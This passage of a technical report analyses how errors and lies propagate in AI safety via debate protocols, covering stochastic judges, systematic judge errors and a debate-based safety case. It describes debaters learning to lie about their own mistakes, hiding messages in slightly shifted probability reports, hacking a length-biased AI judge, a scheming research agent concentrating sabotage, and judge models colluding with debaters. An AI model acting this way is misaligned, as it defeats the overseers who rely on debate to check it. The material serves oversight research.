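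When true claims always survived, losing one of several repeated debates was enough to reject a claim. Now a loss may be the honest prover's fault, so it makes more sense to go by the majority result. The majority of five independent debates is right 95% of the time when each has 20 levels, but only 26% of the time when each has 100, which is worse than a single debate of that depth.

*Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a different formal model, where participants sometimes accept an invalid argument. Further arguments bring the group closer to the truth when participants don't make this error, but can lead it away when they do. When such errors occur, less argumentative strategies do better in long debates.

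Assuming that the dishonest debater never makes mistakes is pessimistic, especially if both debaters are copies of one model. Suppose an honest prover makes a mistake and the dishonest challenger picks that false subclaim. The challenger then has to pick a false subclaim at every later step. If it picks a true one by mistake, the prover is safe again, because it is now defending a true claim.

To include this, let a be the chance that a true claim leads to a false one at the next level, and b the chance that a false claim leads to a true one. Over d levels,

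P(true claim passes) − P(false claim passes) = (1 − a − b)<sup>d</sup>.

If a and b are both 1%, true claims pass 64% of the time at 64 levels and false ones pass 36% of the time. The gap shrinks with depth, but true claims always pass more often. The debate works like a message passed down a line of people who each occasionally reverse it, where two reversals cancel out. If challengers also overlook half of the prover's mistakes, a falls to 0.5%, and true claims pass 79% of the time and false ones 41%.

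So the result depends on whether liars make as many mistakes as honest debaters. If the honest debater has a 1% error rate and the liar errs half as often, the honest debater's chance of winning drops below 50% at about 92 levels. If the liar errs a tenth as often, that happens at about 72 levels.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues based debate on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The model makes this hypothesis more precise. In it, honest debaters keep an advantage at every depth if they err no more often than liars do. If they err more often, they can win short debates but lose long ones.

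*The limits of AI safety via debate*, an online essay, describes a discussion with Rohin Shah in which both agreed that whether debate works depends on this hypothesis. Shah persuaded the essay's author that refuting a lie is easier than it looks, because the refuter only has to keep finding holes and needn't offer a complete alternative. This helps an honest challenger, but it also helps a dishonest one if the honest prover's argument contains an accidental hole.

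### Honest mistakes in repeated runs

The sampling protocol gives an honest prover many chances to go wrong. In the earlier example, with 99 subclaims per split, a depth of 3 and ρ = 4, the prover gives 297 answers per run. Suppose it correctly says that most of the papers support the claim, but is wrong about one of the 66 it counts in favour. That error doesn't change the result of the vote, since it would take 17 wrong answers to overturn it.

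The prover can still lose if the challenger picks that one paper, because the prover then has to defend a wrong answer about it. When the prover answers the next set of subclaims truthfully, those answers contradict its earlier one, and it immediately loses under Li and colleagues' rules.

The risk depends on how the challenger picks. A random draw lands on a wrong answer with probability of about ε at each level, so the chance of losing a run is about dε. A hostile challenger can ignore the prescribed odds and look for mistakes. If it finds every one, the chance of losing a run is

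1 − (1 − ε)<sup>dq</sup> ≤ dqε,

which is up to 99 times as high here. A protocol could prevent this by having a trusted random number generator make the draws, since the proof that lies come to light needs only the right odds. Letting a skilled challenger choose deliberately, which costs nothing against a perfect prover, now puts true claims at risk.

Repeating the debate gives the honest prover more chances to make a mistake. If a claim is rejected after a single loss, accepting no more than 5% of false claims takes about 190 runs. The table gives the share of true claims that survive all 190, assuming the prover's mistakes are independent.

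| Prover's error rate per answer | Survive with random draws | Survive against a hostile challenger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 57% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.4% | 57% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 95% |

A better rule for repeated debates is to reject the prover's claim if the prover loses more often than a set threshold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggested in 2023 that repeated debates could be decided by the majority outcome, but that doesn't work here because a well-hidden liar wins up to 63 out of 64 runs. The threshold has to be above the honest prover's loss rate and below the liar's minimum loss rate of 1/64, or about 1.6%.

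With random draws and an error rate of 1 in 1,000, an honest prover loses about 0.3% of runs. If the judge rejects a claim only at the fifth loss in 590 runs, fewer than 5% of false claims pass, and about 3% of true claims fail, compared with 43% of true claims under the single-loss rule. This rule requires the judge to answer about three times as many questions as the single-loss rule does.

A threshold can work only if honest provers lose less often than liars. With random draws, this means

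dε < 1/ρ<sup>d</sup>.

At a depth of 3, the prover can make up to one mistake in 192 answers, although the number of runs needed grows rapidly near that limit. At a depth of 10, the limit is one in about 10 million. These limits allow an error rate about 60 times higher than the single-loss rule does at a 5% target, but the allowed rate still falls exponentially with depth.

These figures also assume that the prover's mistakes are independent from run to run. A model that misjudges one of the 66 papers will probably misjudge it again. A random draw picks that paper in one run out of 66, so the true claim loses about as often as the best-hidden lie, and more runs won't help distinguish the two. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about 6% of true claims would contain such a mistake at the top level.

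Worse, the prover has a reason to cover up its mistake. If the challenger picks one of the prover's wrong answers at the top level, a prover that stays honest loses at the next step, but one that defends the answer with well-hidden lies has two levels left and may win up to 15 times out of 16. Training on wins and losses could therefore teach a mostly honest prover to lie about its own errors.

Irving and colleagues considered using a different agent for each step of a debate, so that a later agent has no reason to defend an earlier one's unintentional misstatement. But the judge would then have to score individual statements in the middle of a debate, which may be much harder than deciding who won. They also noted that win-or-lose scoring encourages a debater who is behind to take risks, which may include misleading the judge. A graded score could discourage this, but it requires more information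 from the judge.

### Accidental and strategic mistakes

An honest prover makes mistakes wherever its knowledge is weak, while a liar can choose to make them where they help its case most. Because of this difference, UK AISI suspects that guarding only against deliberate mistakes requires less stability.

For example, in the vote among 99 papers, if a prover misjudges each of the 66 supporting papers independently with probability 5%, the chance that it gets 17 or more wrong is below one in 50 million. A liar can overturn the result by lying about 17 of them. However, a single misconception can make a model misjudge many papers in the same way, and its accidental errors then do as much damage as deliberate ones. A vote also can't protect a step that everything else depends on.

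UK AISI also proposes separating honesty from correctness. The current theorem for prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers, which is more than honesty requires. Under UK AISI's tentative definition, a prover is honest if no simple test built from its own abilities does much better than chance at telling its correct runs from its incorrect ones. A prover that gives a wrong date because its training data were wrong could count as honest, unless it could easily have recognized the date as wrong.

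A guarantee of honesty might need less stability and computation than a guarantee of correctness. It would also cover questions with no perfect answer, where debate could at least return the model's best guess. UK AISI has not yet shown that its definition achieves this.

The two kinds of mistake are hard to tell apart in practice, and *The limits of AI safety via debate* lists this among its main concerns. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) found in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a dishonest debater can also exploit a protocol's tolerance for small errors. They studied a 2023 protocol in which the prover reports a probability at each step and the judge penalizes it only if a disputed report is off by more than a set margin. Within that margin, a prover can adjust its reports to convey information about an unrelated hypothesis and still win. Each report may reveal very little, but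 the total information revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

This abuse doesn't make the verdict wrong, so counting wins and losses wouldn't detect it. Holland and colleagues add a check for discrepancies that persist over a window of several rounds. This helps distinguish unbiased slips, which tend to cancel out, from deliberate shading, which keeps erring in the same direction. The check reduces the room for manipulation but does not eliminate it, and it gives the judge more work.

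### How many mistakes can a safety case allow?

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* accepts from the start that a debate-trained system will make some mistakes. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by faking results. The argument rests on four claims:

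1. Training has brought the debaters to an approximate equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps that share below a slightly higher limit, δ.
4. A system with an error rate of δ can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

In the sketch, the agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. The fourth claim depends on sabotage requiring some minimum number of bad actions, Z. The sketch treats every wrong answer as dishonest and assumes that each one does as much damage as possible, so for this claim it doesn't matter whether a wrong answer was an accident or sabotage.

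Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per period and 1% of them are bad, independently of each other. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions, the chance of reaching that number in a period is below one in a million. If it takes five, the chance is 97%. If it takes only one, the rate of bad actions must be no higher than about one in 20,000 to keep the risk below 5%.

A scheming agent would concentrate its bad actions, though. An average error rate of 1% would allow every action to be bad in one period out of a hundred, so the limit has to hold within each period. To achieve this, the sketch relies on frequent retraining, with debates checking every action. It also relies on the resets to stop the agent from coordinating across periods.

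The finished paper faces a stricter test, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it several times. The developers use the paper only if it comes out as true every time. This is the single-loss rule again, with the same drawback. In the harsh two-sided model, with 20 levels and ε = 1%, requiring five wins out of five cuts the share of false papers that pass from 18% to 0.02%, but it also cuts the share of true papers that pass from 82% to 37%. This may be a reasonable trade for a safety case, because rejecting a good paper wastes work but does no harm.

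The first two claims pose the larger difficulty. The sketch is written with prover-estimator debate in mind, and Theorem 6.2 could support the second claim, but only if the distance from equilibrium and the honest strategy's failures each stay within a strict limit of δ/ρ<sup>d+1</sup>. The table applies this limit to several debates with δ set to 1%, a value at which the theorem allows wrong answers on nearly 5% of questions.

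| ρ | Depth | Questions on which the honest strategy may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 1 in 506 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 in 25,600 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 in 204,800 |
| 4 | 10 | 1 in 419 million |

Even when deployment can tolerate mistakes on 5% of questions, the honest strategy must therefore fail on far fewer than 5%. The theorem assumes that a nearly perfect honest strategy exists, but guarantees only that training finds something much less accurate. The allowed failure rate is proportional to δ, the tolerance in deployment, so doubling δ doubles it, but with ρ = 2 one more level of debate halves it again.

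Under Brown-Cohen and colleagues' definition, the prover also fails if there is even one subclaim it can't answer, even if the debate never reaches that subclaim. A tree of ten halvings has 2,046 subclaims below the original question. If the prover's errors were independent, it could get only about one subclaim in 419 million wrong to meet the condition.

These are sufficient conditions, so debate might work with less accuracy than the theorem requires. But the sketch offers little evidence that training would reach even a rough equilibrium. It suggests checking that returns from further training are diminishing, but this check can't detect a shortfall of a few millionths. It also notes that games of this type can be solved efficiently when they are small enough to write out as a table, but a debate between language models is too large for that.

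The allowance fits best when debates are shallow and their claims rest on several pieces of evidence that agree. An honest prover that fails on one question in a thousand would meet its part of the condition only in the first row of the table.

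## What if the judge's answers vary at random?

So far, the judge has usually given a single, correct answer to each question, but real judgments vary. Suppose a researcher asks an AI system whether caffeine improves learning in college students. The plan is to collect the existing studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest together. Of four people shown the same study, three might see a clear flaw and one might not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this example in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, which includes a protocol for judges whose answers vary in this way.

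A *stochastic oracle* models a judge whose answers vary at random. Each question has a fixed probability of getting the answer yes, and each time someone asks it, the answer is an independent draw. This is like asking the opinion of a person picked at random from a large population. The model also covers other noisy sources, such as measurements.

The split of opinion in the population counts as the truth here. If 75% of people think a study is flawed, the debaters have to predict 75%, even if the study is sound. The model therefore doesn't account for mistakes that most people share.

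### How tiny shifts add up

If the judge's answers never vary, the prover can write out every step of a computation, and the challenger can point to a wrong one for the judge to check. This check becomes unreliable when the answers vary. An honest prover who writes that the caffeine study is flawed loses a quarter of the challenges on that step, and a dishonest one who writes that it is sound survives a quarter of them. Since either answer could have come up, a prover could also choose, at every step, the answer that suits its case. To prevent this, the prover has to state the probability of each answer.

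Small errors in these probabilities can still change the result. Suppose that 1,000 randomly chosen reviewers each check one clause of a contract, and the contract passes only if nobody objects. If one person in 1,000 would object to any given clause, the contract passes 37% of the time. If a prover reports a 0% chance of objection for every clause, the contract passes every time, although each report is off by only a tenth of a percentage point. The judge would have to ask about 3,000 people, three times as many as the whole review needs, to have a 95% chance of hearing at least one objection to a given clause.

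In general, over a computation of T steps, shifts of about 1/T in each answer can add up to a large change in the result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore restrict how sensitive the computation may be. A computation is *K-Lipschitz* if, for every input and every alternative judge,

change in P(result is yes) < K × (largest change in P(yes) on any one question).

Every computation of T steps meets this condition with K of order T. If the probability of each answer changes by at most s, the chance that any of the T answers comes out differently is at most Ts, so the probability of the final result also changes by at most Ts.

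K plays much the same role for a whole computation as stability ρ does for a single split. If the right answers at the bottom of a tree are certain and all d levels of splits are ρ-stable, K is at most ρ<sup>d</sup>. K can therefore be very large for a deep tree.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast the average answer in a population with whether the number of yes answers is odd or even. The average has a small K because it hardly changes if a few reports are slightly off. A single error can change whether the count is odd or even, so K is large in that case. The next table applies the definition of K to these and other rules for 99 questions, each put to one random person. The values were calculated for this report and are not published figures.

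| How the 99 answers decide the result | K |
|---|---|
| Use the answer to one question picked at random | 1 |
| Majority, if each answer is yes with probability 2/3 | about 4 |
| Majority, if each answer is yes with probability 52.5% | about 8 |
| All must be yes, and each is certain to be | 99 |
| Odd or even number of yes answers, each answer certain | 99 |

With the two-thirds majority, K stays below 6 however many questions there are. But if the vote stays as close as in the third row, K grows with the square root of the number of questions.

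A meta-analysis plausibly has a small K if its conclusion rests on many studies that agree, and a large K if it depends on a single big trial. Legal drafting is harder, because K can be close to the number of passages if every passage has to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues open their paper with laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

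Chen and colleagues argue that a result that depends on human judgment isn't very meaningful unless it still holds when a few answers are wrong. They suggest adding redundancy by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority. This works well on clear questions. If 75% of people would say yes, a majority of 101 people almost always says yes, and still does if the share drops to 70%. On an evenly split question, redundancy makes the result more sensitive to small shifts in opinion. A shift from 50% to 55% raises the chance of a majority yes from 50% to about 84%.

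### The protocol

The original computation must give the right answer more than two-thirds of the time. The prover claims that this answer is yes, and the challenger disputes it. Unlike bisection, the debate goes through all T steps in order:

1. The prover states the probability that the next answer is yes, given the answers so far.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1, without seeing the other's. Their sum, minus 1 if it is 1 or more, is the shared random number.
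3. If the shared number is no larger than the stated probability, the answer to this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. The challenger can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. The judge then collects many answers to that one question, and the prover wins if its probability is close enough to the share of yes answers.
5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the last answer is the verdict.

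For example, suppose the prover states a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study. The debaters draw 0.62 and 0.81, which add up to 1.43, and they drop the whole number to get a shared number of 0.43. This is below 0.75, so the debate treats the study as flawed and leaves it out. If the challenger estimates that the real chance is 60%, it can stop the debate here, and the judge polls human raters.

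The shared number is fair as long as at least one debater draws its number honestly. If the prover made the draws alone, it could state the correct probability every time and still choose every answer.

### How the proof keeps errors from adding up

The proof treats bad luck and small lies separately. It uses a tolerance of τ = 1/(150K), which is two-thirds of a percentage point when K = 1.

Bad luck enters because honest debaters estimate each probability by sampling their own predictions of human answers. They take

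192 ln(100T)/τ<sup>2</sup>

samples per step. By a standard bound on sampling error, an estimate is then off by τ/8 or more with probability at most 1/(50T). Over T steps, the chance that a debater makes even one bad estimate is at most 1/50.

This is the same error budget as δ/d in recursive debate, with T steps instead of d levels and a target of 2%. The earlier calculations held the error rate ε fixed, but here the debaters can reduce it by sampling more. The chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially with the number of samples, so the number needed per step grows only logarithmically with T. Going from a thousand steps to a million takes 60% more samples per step. However, sampling removes only the noise in a debater's predictions. It won't correct a model of human judgment that is off by a few percentage points.

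Lies are harder to rule out because the prover can shade every report slightly. The challenger stops the debate if a report differs from its own estimate by τ/2 or more, and the judge rules against the prover if the report differs from the sampled share by τ/4 or more. A prover whose report is off by at least 3τ/4 will therefore almost certainly lose. Smaller lies can survive, perhaps in every round. But a debate with only small lies gives the same result as running the original computation with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are all within τ of the real ones. By the K-Lipschitz condition, the lies together shift the result by at most

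K × τ = 1/150,

however many steps there are.

An honest prover with a true claim therefore wins with probability at least

(2/3 − 1/150) × 49/50 × 49/50 ≈ 63%.

One factor of 49/50 covers a bad estimate by the prover in any round, and the other covers a misleading sample drawn by the judge. The judge samples at most once, so the second risk doesn't grow with T. A dishonest prover with a false claim wins with probability at most

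1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

Here 1/25 accounts for the chance that a large lie gets through, and 1/50 accounts for the rounds in which an honest challenger stops the debate by mistake. In the theorem, these results appear as completeness 3/5 and soundness 2/5. Repeating the debate independently about 70 times and taking the majority result brings the error below 5%.

The K-Lipschitz condition compares the real judge with another judge whose probabilities are also fixed, but a prover can change its lies depending on what has already happened. This matters if a computation asks the same 50–50 question many times and counts how often an answer matches the previous one. A constant 51% chance of yes makes a match 50.02% likely, while always shifting the chance one percentage point towards the previous answer makes it 51% likely. So K has to be large enough to cover lies that depend on the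 history. The later proofs by Holland and colleagues explicitly rely on this stronger condition.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also had a computer check the protocol's correctness. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* (2023) contains the proof in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every step. The checked version uses somewhat different constants and measures the protocol's work only by the number of questions to the judge.

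### Twenty million answers to one question

If the challenger stops the debate, the judge needs a number of answers proportional to K<sup>2</sup>. With the paper's constants, the number is

192 × (150K)<sup>2</sup> × ln 100,

which is about 20 million for K = 1 and about 300 million for the two-thirds vote among 99 questions. All of these are answers to a single question, such as whether one caffeine study has a clear flaw.

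The point of the theorem is that this number is the same for a thousand steps as for a trillion. But without a debate, people could carry out the computation themselves by answering at most T questions. With these constants, the protocol therefore saves human effort only for computations of more than 20 million steps, even when K = 1. For a few hundred caffeine studies, it would take far less effort to ask people about every one. And if K grows as fast as the square root of T, as it does in close votes, the protocol doesn't save effort for computations of any length.

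The figure is an upper bound from a proof that uses convenient round numbers, so it doesn't show how many answers a working system would need. With the sharper bound on sampling error that Holland and colleagues use, a sixth as many answers, about 3.3 million, would be enough. Allowing lies to shift the result by 1/15 instead of 1/150 reduces this to about 33,000. Honest provers would then win at least 57% of debates over true claims, and dishonest ones at most 46% of debates over false claims, so the verdict would still be informative, but settling a claim would take more repetitions.

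A poll of N people has a random error of about 1/√N, so detecting a difference of 1/K takes about K<sup>2</sup> answers. Better constants don't remove this factor of K<sup>2</sup>.

The judge also polls people only when the challenger stops the debate, which rarely happens when both debaters are honest. A model trained to imitate human raters could supply the answers cheaply, but it would make its own mistakes.

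### How little a reliable judge has to read

The judge's workload is very different if its readings are reliable. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines *debate query complexity* as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right verdict. The paper assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power.

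In a debate about a computation built from s logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one, the prover writes down the output of every gate, and the challenger writes down the location of a wrong one. The judge reads log<sub>2</sub> s bits for the location and three more for that gate's output and two inputs. For a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits in total.

No protocol can do much better. A judge who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one based on those already read, could look at no more than 2<sup>ℓ</sup> different positions across all possible runs. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must be able to look at any of them, so it must read at least log<sub>2</sub> n bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Choosing positions at random reduces this by at most about three bits, even if the judge is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

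Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a short hint that depends only on the question's length. A million-bit question takes at least around 20 readings. They conclude that this figure holds however complex the problem is, but under their protocol a computation whose number of gates is the square of the question's length would take up to 43, and harder problems could take more.

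Occasional misreadings would do limited damage here. A judge who misreads each bit 1% of the time gets all 23 right in 79% of debates, and reading each bit several times would raise that share. The judge needs 23 bits here rather than 20 million answers because checking one gate takes logic, while checking a stated probability of 75% means measuring opinion in a population. The 2026 paper leaves open how many readings a debate needs when the computation includes questions of human judgment, or when the debaters have limited computing power.

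### Small lies with a large hidden effect

The K-Lipschitz condition limits how much small lies can change the verdict, but it doesn't prevent the hidden messages that Holland and colleagues found in this protocol. In a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a prover could signal whether neglected maintenance caused the damage by shifting its probabilities slightly one way for yes and the other way for no.

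If each report is off by less than τ/16, the prover's chance of winning provably changes by at most about 1.3 percentage points. For K = 1, τ/16 is about 0.04 percentage points. The information revealed grows with the number of rounds and the square of the shift, so at a shift just under τ/16, the judge could work out the hidden message after roughly six million rounds. Similarly, it can take millions of tosses to tell which side a slightly biased coin favours.

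Honest errors don't accumulate like this. An honest report is the average of new random samples, so its expected value is exactly right, and the next answer drawn from it is yes with exactly the true probability. Holland and colleagues therefore don't need the 1/150 allowance for shifted probabilities when reports are honest.

The paper's check for persistent discrepancies works because a constant shift adds up to W times its size over W rounds, while random errors grow only with the square root of W. The judge can therefore detect a constant shift of τ/√W. To catch shifts of τ/16, the judge has to examine 256 rounds and take a separate sample for each. With the paper's constants and K = 1, that requires about 11 billion answers.

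## What if the judge's errors lie where a debater can find them?

Neither debater can plan around a judge's random mistakes. A systematic mistake is one the judge makes every time the same question comes up. For example, many people believe a fair coin is more likely to land tails after five heads in a row. Asking them again doesn't correct the mistake, and asking more people may not either.

Mistakes that a debater can find do more damage in a debate than in an ordinary survey because the debaters choose which question the judge sees. Suppose a true claim about a betting strategy rests on eight small claims, three levels down. The judge is wrong about only one of them, which says that past coin tosses don't affect the next one. A challenger who picks halves at random reaches that claim in one debate out of eight, but one who knows about the judge's mistake goes there every time, so the true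 claim always loses. The mistake also helps false claims, because a prover defending a losing strategy has to put a falsehood somewhere and can choose to say that tails is due, which the judge will accept.

The next table extends this example to larger trees. It is a calculation, not a published result. It assumes that the judge misjudges 1% of the possible bottom claims. These mistakes are independent across claims, but the judge misjudges a given claim the same way every time. The calculation also assumes that the dishonest debater knows all of these mistakes and that the honest one never exploits them.

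| Levels of halving | Bottom claims | Wrong verdicts if errors are random | Wrong verdicts if the liar can find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1% | 8% |
| 6 | 64 | 1% | 47% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1% | over 99.9% |

To keep wrong verdicts below 5% at ten levels, the judge could misjudge only about one bottom claim in 20,000, and each further level halves the tolerable error rate. The honest side could also use the judge's mistakes to win some debates it would otherwise lose, for instance by steering a lying prover to a true step that the judge wrongly rejects. Training on verdicts therefore rewards both sides for learning where the judge makes mistakes.

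### A judge that liked long answers

Researchers call exploiting a judge's errors *judge hacking*. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) warns that advanced AI systems may learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and intuitions. Judge hacking has already happened with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticize the solutions. A weaker model, fixed during training, decided whether each solution was correct. In early runs the judge favoured length, so the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem.

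A limit of up to 150 words per critique stopped this. The judge then stayed about as good at telling right solutions from wrong ones, but got steadily worse when the solver trained without a critic. The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without. So debate can protect a weak judge, but Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default unless developers restrict the players. They also note that the limit prevents some explanations that might have helped the judge.

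These debates had only one critique, and the bias was easy to spot from the length of the responses. A bias that affects only certain questions is harder to fix with a general rule, because the developers may not know which questions it affects.

### Letting the challenger overrule the judge

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, starts from the assumption that the judge makes few mistakes but nobody knows where. More precisely, if we draw a question x from some distribution μ, then

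P(the judge is wrong about x) ≤ β.

The goal is to find out whether any set of mistakes that small could change the answer, and to report uncertainty if one could. Irving lets the challenger play the faulty judge. The challenger chooses a set of questions to reject, making up at most a share β of μ. If the debate reaches one of them, the challenger can replace the judge's answer with any other. If both sides have unlimited computing power, the prover can win exactly when it has an argument that survives every such set of errors.

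In the earlier vote among 99 papers, if each paper is equally likely under μ and β = 10%, the challenger can reject nine. If the judge would accept 66 papers as support, at least 57 remain and the claim stands. If the judge would accept 55, the challenger can cut this to 46, and the claim fails. The opposite claim also fails, because 55 is already a majority. Neither side can be defended, so the right output is "uncertain". Claims whose parts must all be true are easy to defeat, because rejecting one part is enough.

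The choice of μ matters because it could describe either the questions people normally face or the questions trained debaters bring to the judge, and Irving warns that these may be very different. If the judge is wrong about 1% of everyday questions, and debates always end at a strange kind of question that makes up 0.5% of them, the judge could be wrong in every debate and the assumption would still hold. Developers can observe which questions the debaters bring, but they would still have to assume that the judge is reliable on those questions.

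Chen and colleagues measure the error rate only over the questions that come up in a computation, so irrelevant everyday questions can't dilute it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) sets limits on how often, in each round, a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. When a debater picks the question, those limits would have to hold for the worst question it can find.

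There is also a practical problem with Irving's rule. The challenger's list of rejected questions could be far too long to write down, so Irving proposes using a saved copy of the challenger, called Cliff, in its place:

1. The developers save Cliff before the debate begins.
2. They ask Cliff whether it rejects a given question, and reset it after each one so that its answers can't depend on earlier questions.
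3. They draw random questions from μ and check that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. The debate goes ahead, and the challenger may set the answer to any question that Cliff rejects.

Cliff has to work out in advance which mistakes would matter, which could be very hard. Building up a list of them during the debate might be easier, but different branches can ask the same question, so each branch can't simply get its own share of the rejections. If the debaters have limited computing power, the protocol covers only sets of mistakes they can describe efficiently. Irving expects something useful can still be proved in that case, but isn't confident.

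### Who decides how often the judge is wrong?

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could measure β when many of the questions have no known answers to compare with. Irving gave two options. The first is to put more resources into some questions, for example by giving a team of experts extra time, and see how often the ordinary judge disagrees with them. This also requires knowing μ. The second is to raise β until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the most caution that still lets the system make progress, which may be less than developers need.

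Wei Dai also gave an example in which the protocol seems to protect against too much. Suppose the debate is about whether a particular program ever stops, the judge can answer such questions, and μ covers all programs equally. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny share of the total, so the challenger can reject all of them. The prover then needs a proof that doesn't rely on the judge. Irving's reply did not address this example.

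Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thought that a single error rate was too simple. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a particular direction. Dearnaley would like AI systems to study these patterns and correct for them, but they would first have to be aligned well enough to do that properly.

### What the safety case needs from people

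*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* argues that the judge's random errors "should wash out over the course of training", so its safety argument depends on the systematic ones. Simple arithmetic supports this. If the judge reverses 10% of verdicts at random, and debaters otherwise play well, honesty wins 90% of the time, so training still favours honesty on every question. But if the reversed 10% are all on one subject, training favours lying on that subject, and more training reinforces the lying.

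The sketch requires one limit on how far human judgment systematically departs from the truth, and another on how far the AI model that imitates human judgment systematically departs from it. For the first, developers could run trial debates in mathematics, where they can check the answers, but good results there may not carry over to other fields. In fields without checkable answers, they could look for known biases but would miss unknown ones. For the second, the main worry is that the judge model deliberately misrepresents human views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Developers might argue that the model isn't capable of this, but that may not hold as judge models improve.

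The sketch leaves open how low the systematic error has to be. In the halving example, with ten levels and a liar who knows every mistake, the judge could be wrong on at most one bottom claim in 20,000. If the liar can find only a tenth of the mistakes, the judge can make about ten times as many. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on how well the debaters know the judge, and it may fall as they train. Trial debates would need well-trained debaters who are trying to mislead, since a test on ordinary questions could miss the mistakes such debaters would exploit.

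According to the sketch, getting good human input is likely to be one of the hardest parts of the argument. The sketch restricts the system to AI research partly because moral and emotional biases should matter less there. It also suggests letting debaters block questions that people tend to get wrong, which is close to what Irving's rule does.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Game programmers ran into a related problem around 1980. A chess program usually can't search to the end of the game, so it looks some number of moves ahead, estimates who is winning in each position it reaches, and assumes that each side will play for the estimates that favour it most. These estimates have the same role as the judge's rulings in a debate, because players, like debaters, aim for favourable ones whether or not they are correct.

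Nau (1980) proved in *Pathology on Game Trees* that, for an infinite class of games, searching deeper makes the choice of move more and more random unless the search reaches the end of the game. Beal found the same effect in a simple model, and it became known as game-tree pathology. Nearly everyone had believed that searching deeper gave better moves.

A debate with two options per turn shows how the errors grow. The debaters speak alternately, each choosing between two statements, and the judge rules at the end. Let x be the share of positions that the debater about to speak can win. This debater loses only if both statements lead to positions the opponent can win, which has probability x<sup>2</sup> if the two are independent. One level further up, the share is

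x′ = 1 − x<sup>2</sup>.

It stays the same from level to level only if x<sup>2</sup> + x − 1 = 0, so x ≈ 0.618. Now suppose a bias in the judge shifts the share at the bottom by a small amount s. One level up, it becomes

1 − (0.618 + s)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 0.618 − 1.24s.

The shift has grown by a factor of 1.24. Its sign changes because the other debater is now about to speak.

The table applies this rule upwards, starting with a judge who favours the opening debater by one percentage point. The last column shows a judge with no such leaning who misjudges 1% of the final questions in each direction, using error equations from *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model* (Luštrek, 2004). Both debaters know how the judge will rule on every question.

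| Statements in the debate | Opener can win, fair judge | Opener can win, biased judge | Wrong winner if 1% of rulings are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8% | 62.8% | 1% |
| 6 | 61.8% | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 61.8% | 69.8% | 7.5% |
| 20 | 61.8% | 98.3% | 34% |

After 20 statements, the one-point bias decides nearly every debate, whatever the question. Pearl proved the general result that almost all deep trees have the same winner away from the balance point, as Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2025) explain in *AlphaBeta is not as good as you think*.

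Errors grow more slowly here than in the halving example because the honest debater also has choices and can often avoid a question the judge would get wrong. Deeper debates could still be better if they ended in easier questions. To offset the growth in errors, each extra statement would have to cut the judge's error rate by about a fifth, compared with half for each extra level in the halving example.

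Looking further ahead can lead to worse choices even when estimates improve near the end of a game. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, Nau (1982) studied a game that Pearl had invented, played on a board with a random 0 or 1 on each square. The players take turns cutting the board in half and discarding one half, and the last square decides the winner. The program estimated its chances by counting the remaining 1s, which became much more accurate towards the end. With 14 moves left and only one of two choices winning, the program chose correctly 60% of the time when it looked one move ahead, but did no better than chance when it looked 12 moves ahead.

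### Are arguments more like chess?

Chess programs do play better when they search deeper. Nau suspected this was because a strong position usually leads to other strong positions, whereas neighbouring positions in Pearl's game are unrelated. To test this, Nau gave every move a random value of plus or minus one and used the sum of the moves along each path to set the value of the final square. Neighbouring positions then shared most of their history. With 14 moves to go, looking 12 moves ahead instead of one now raised the share of correct choices from 88% to 98%.

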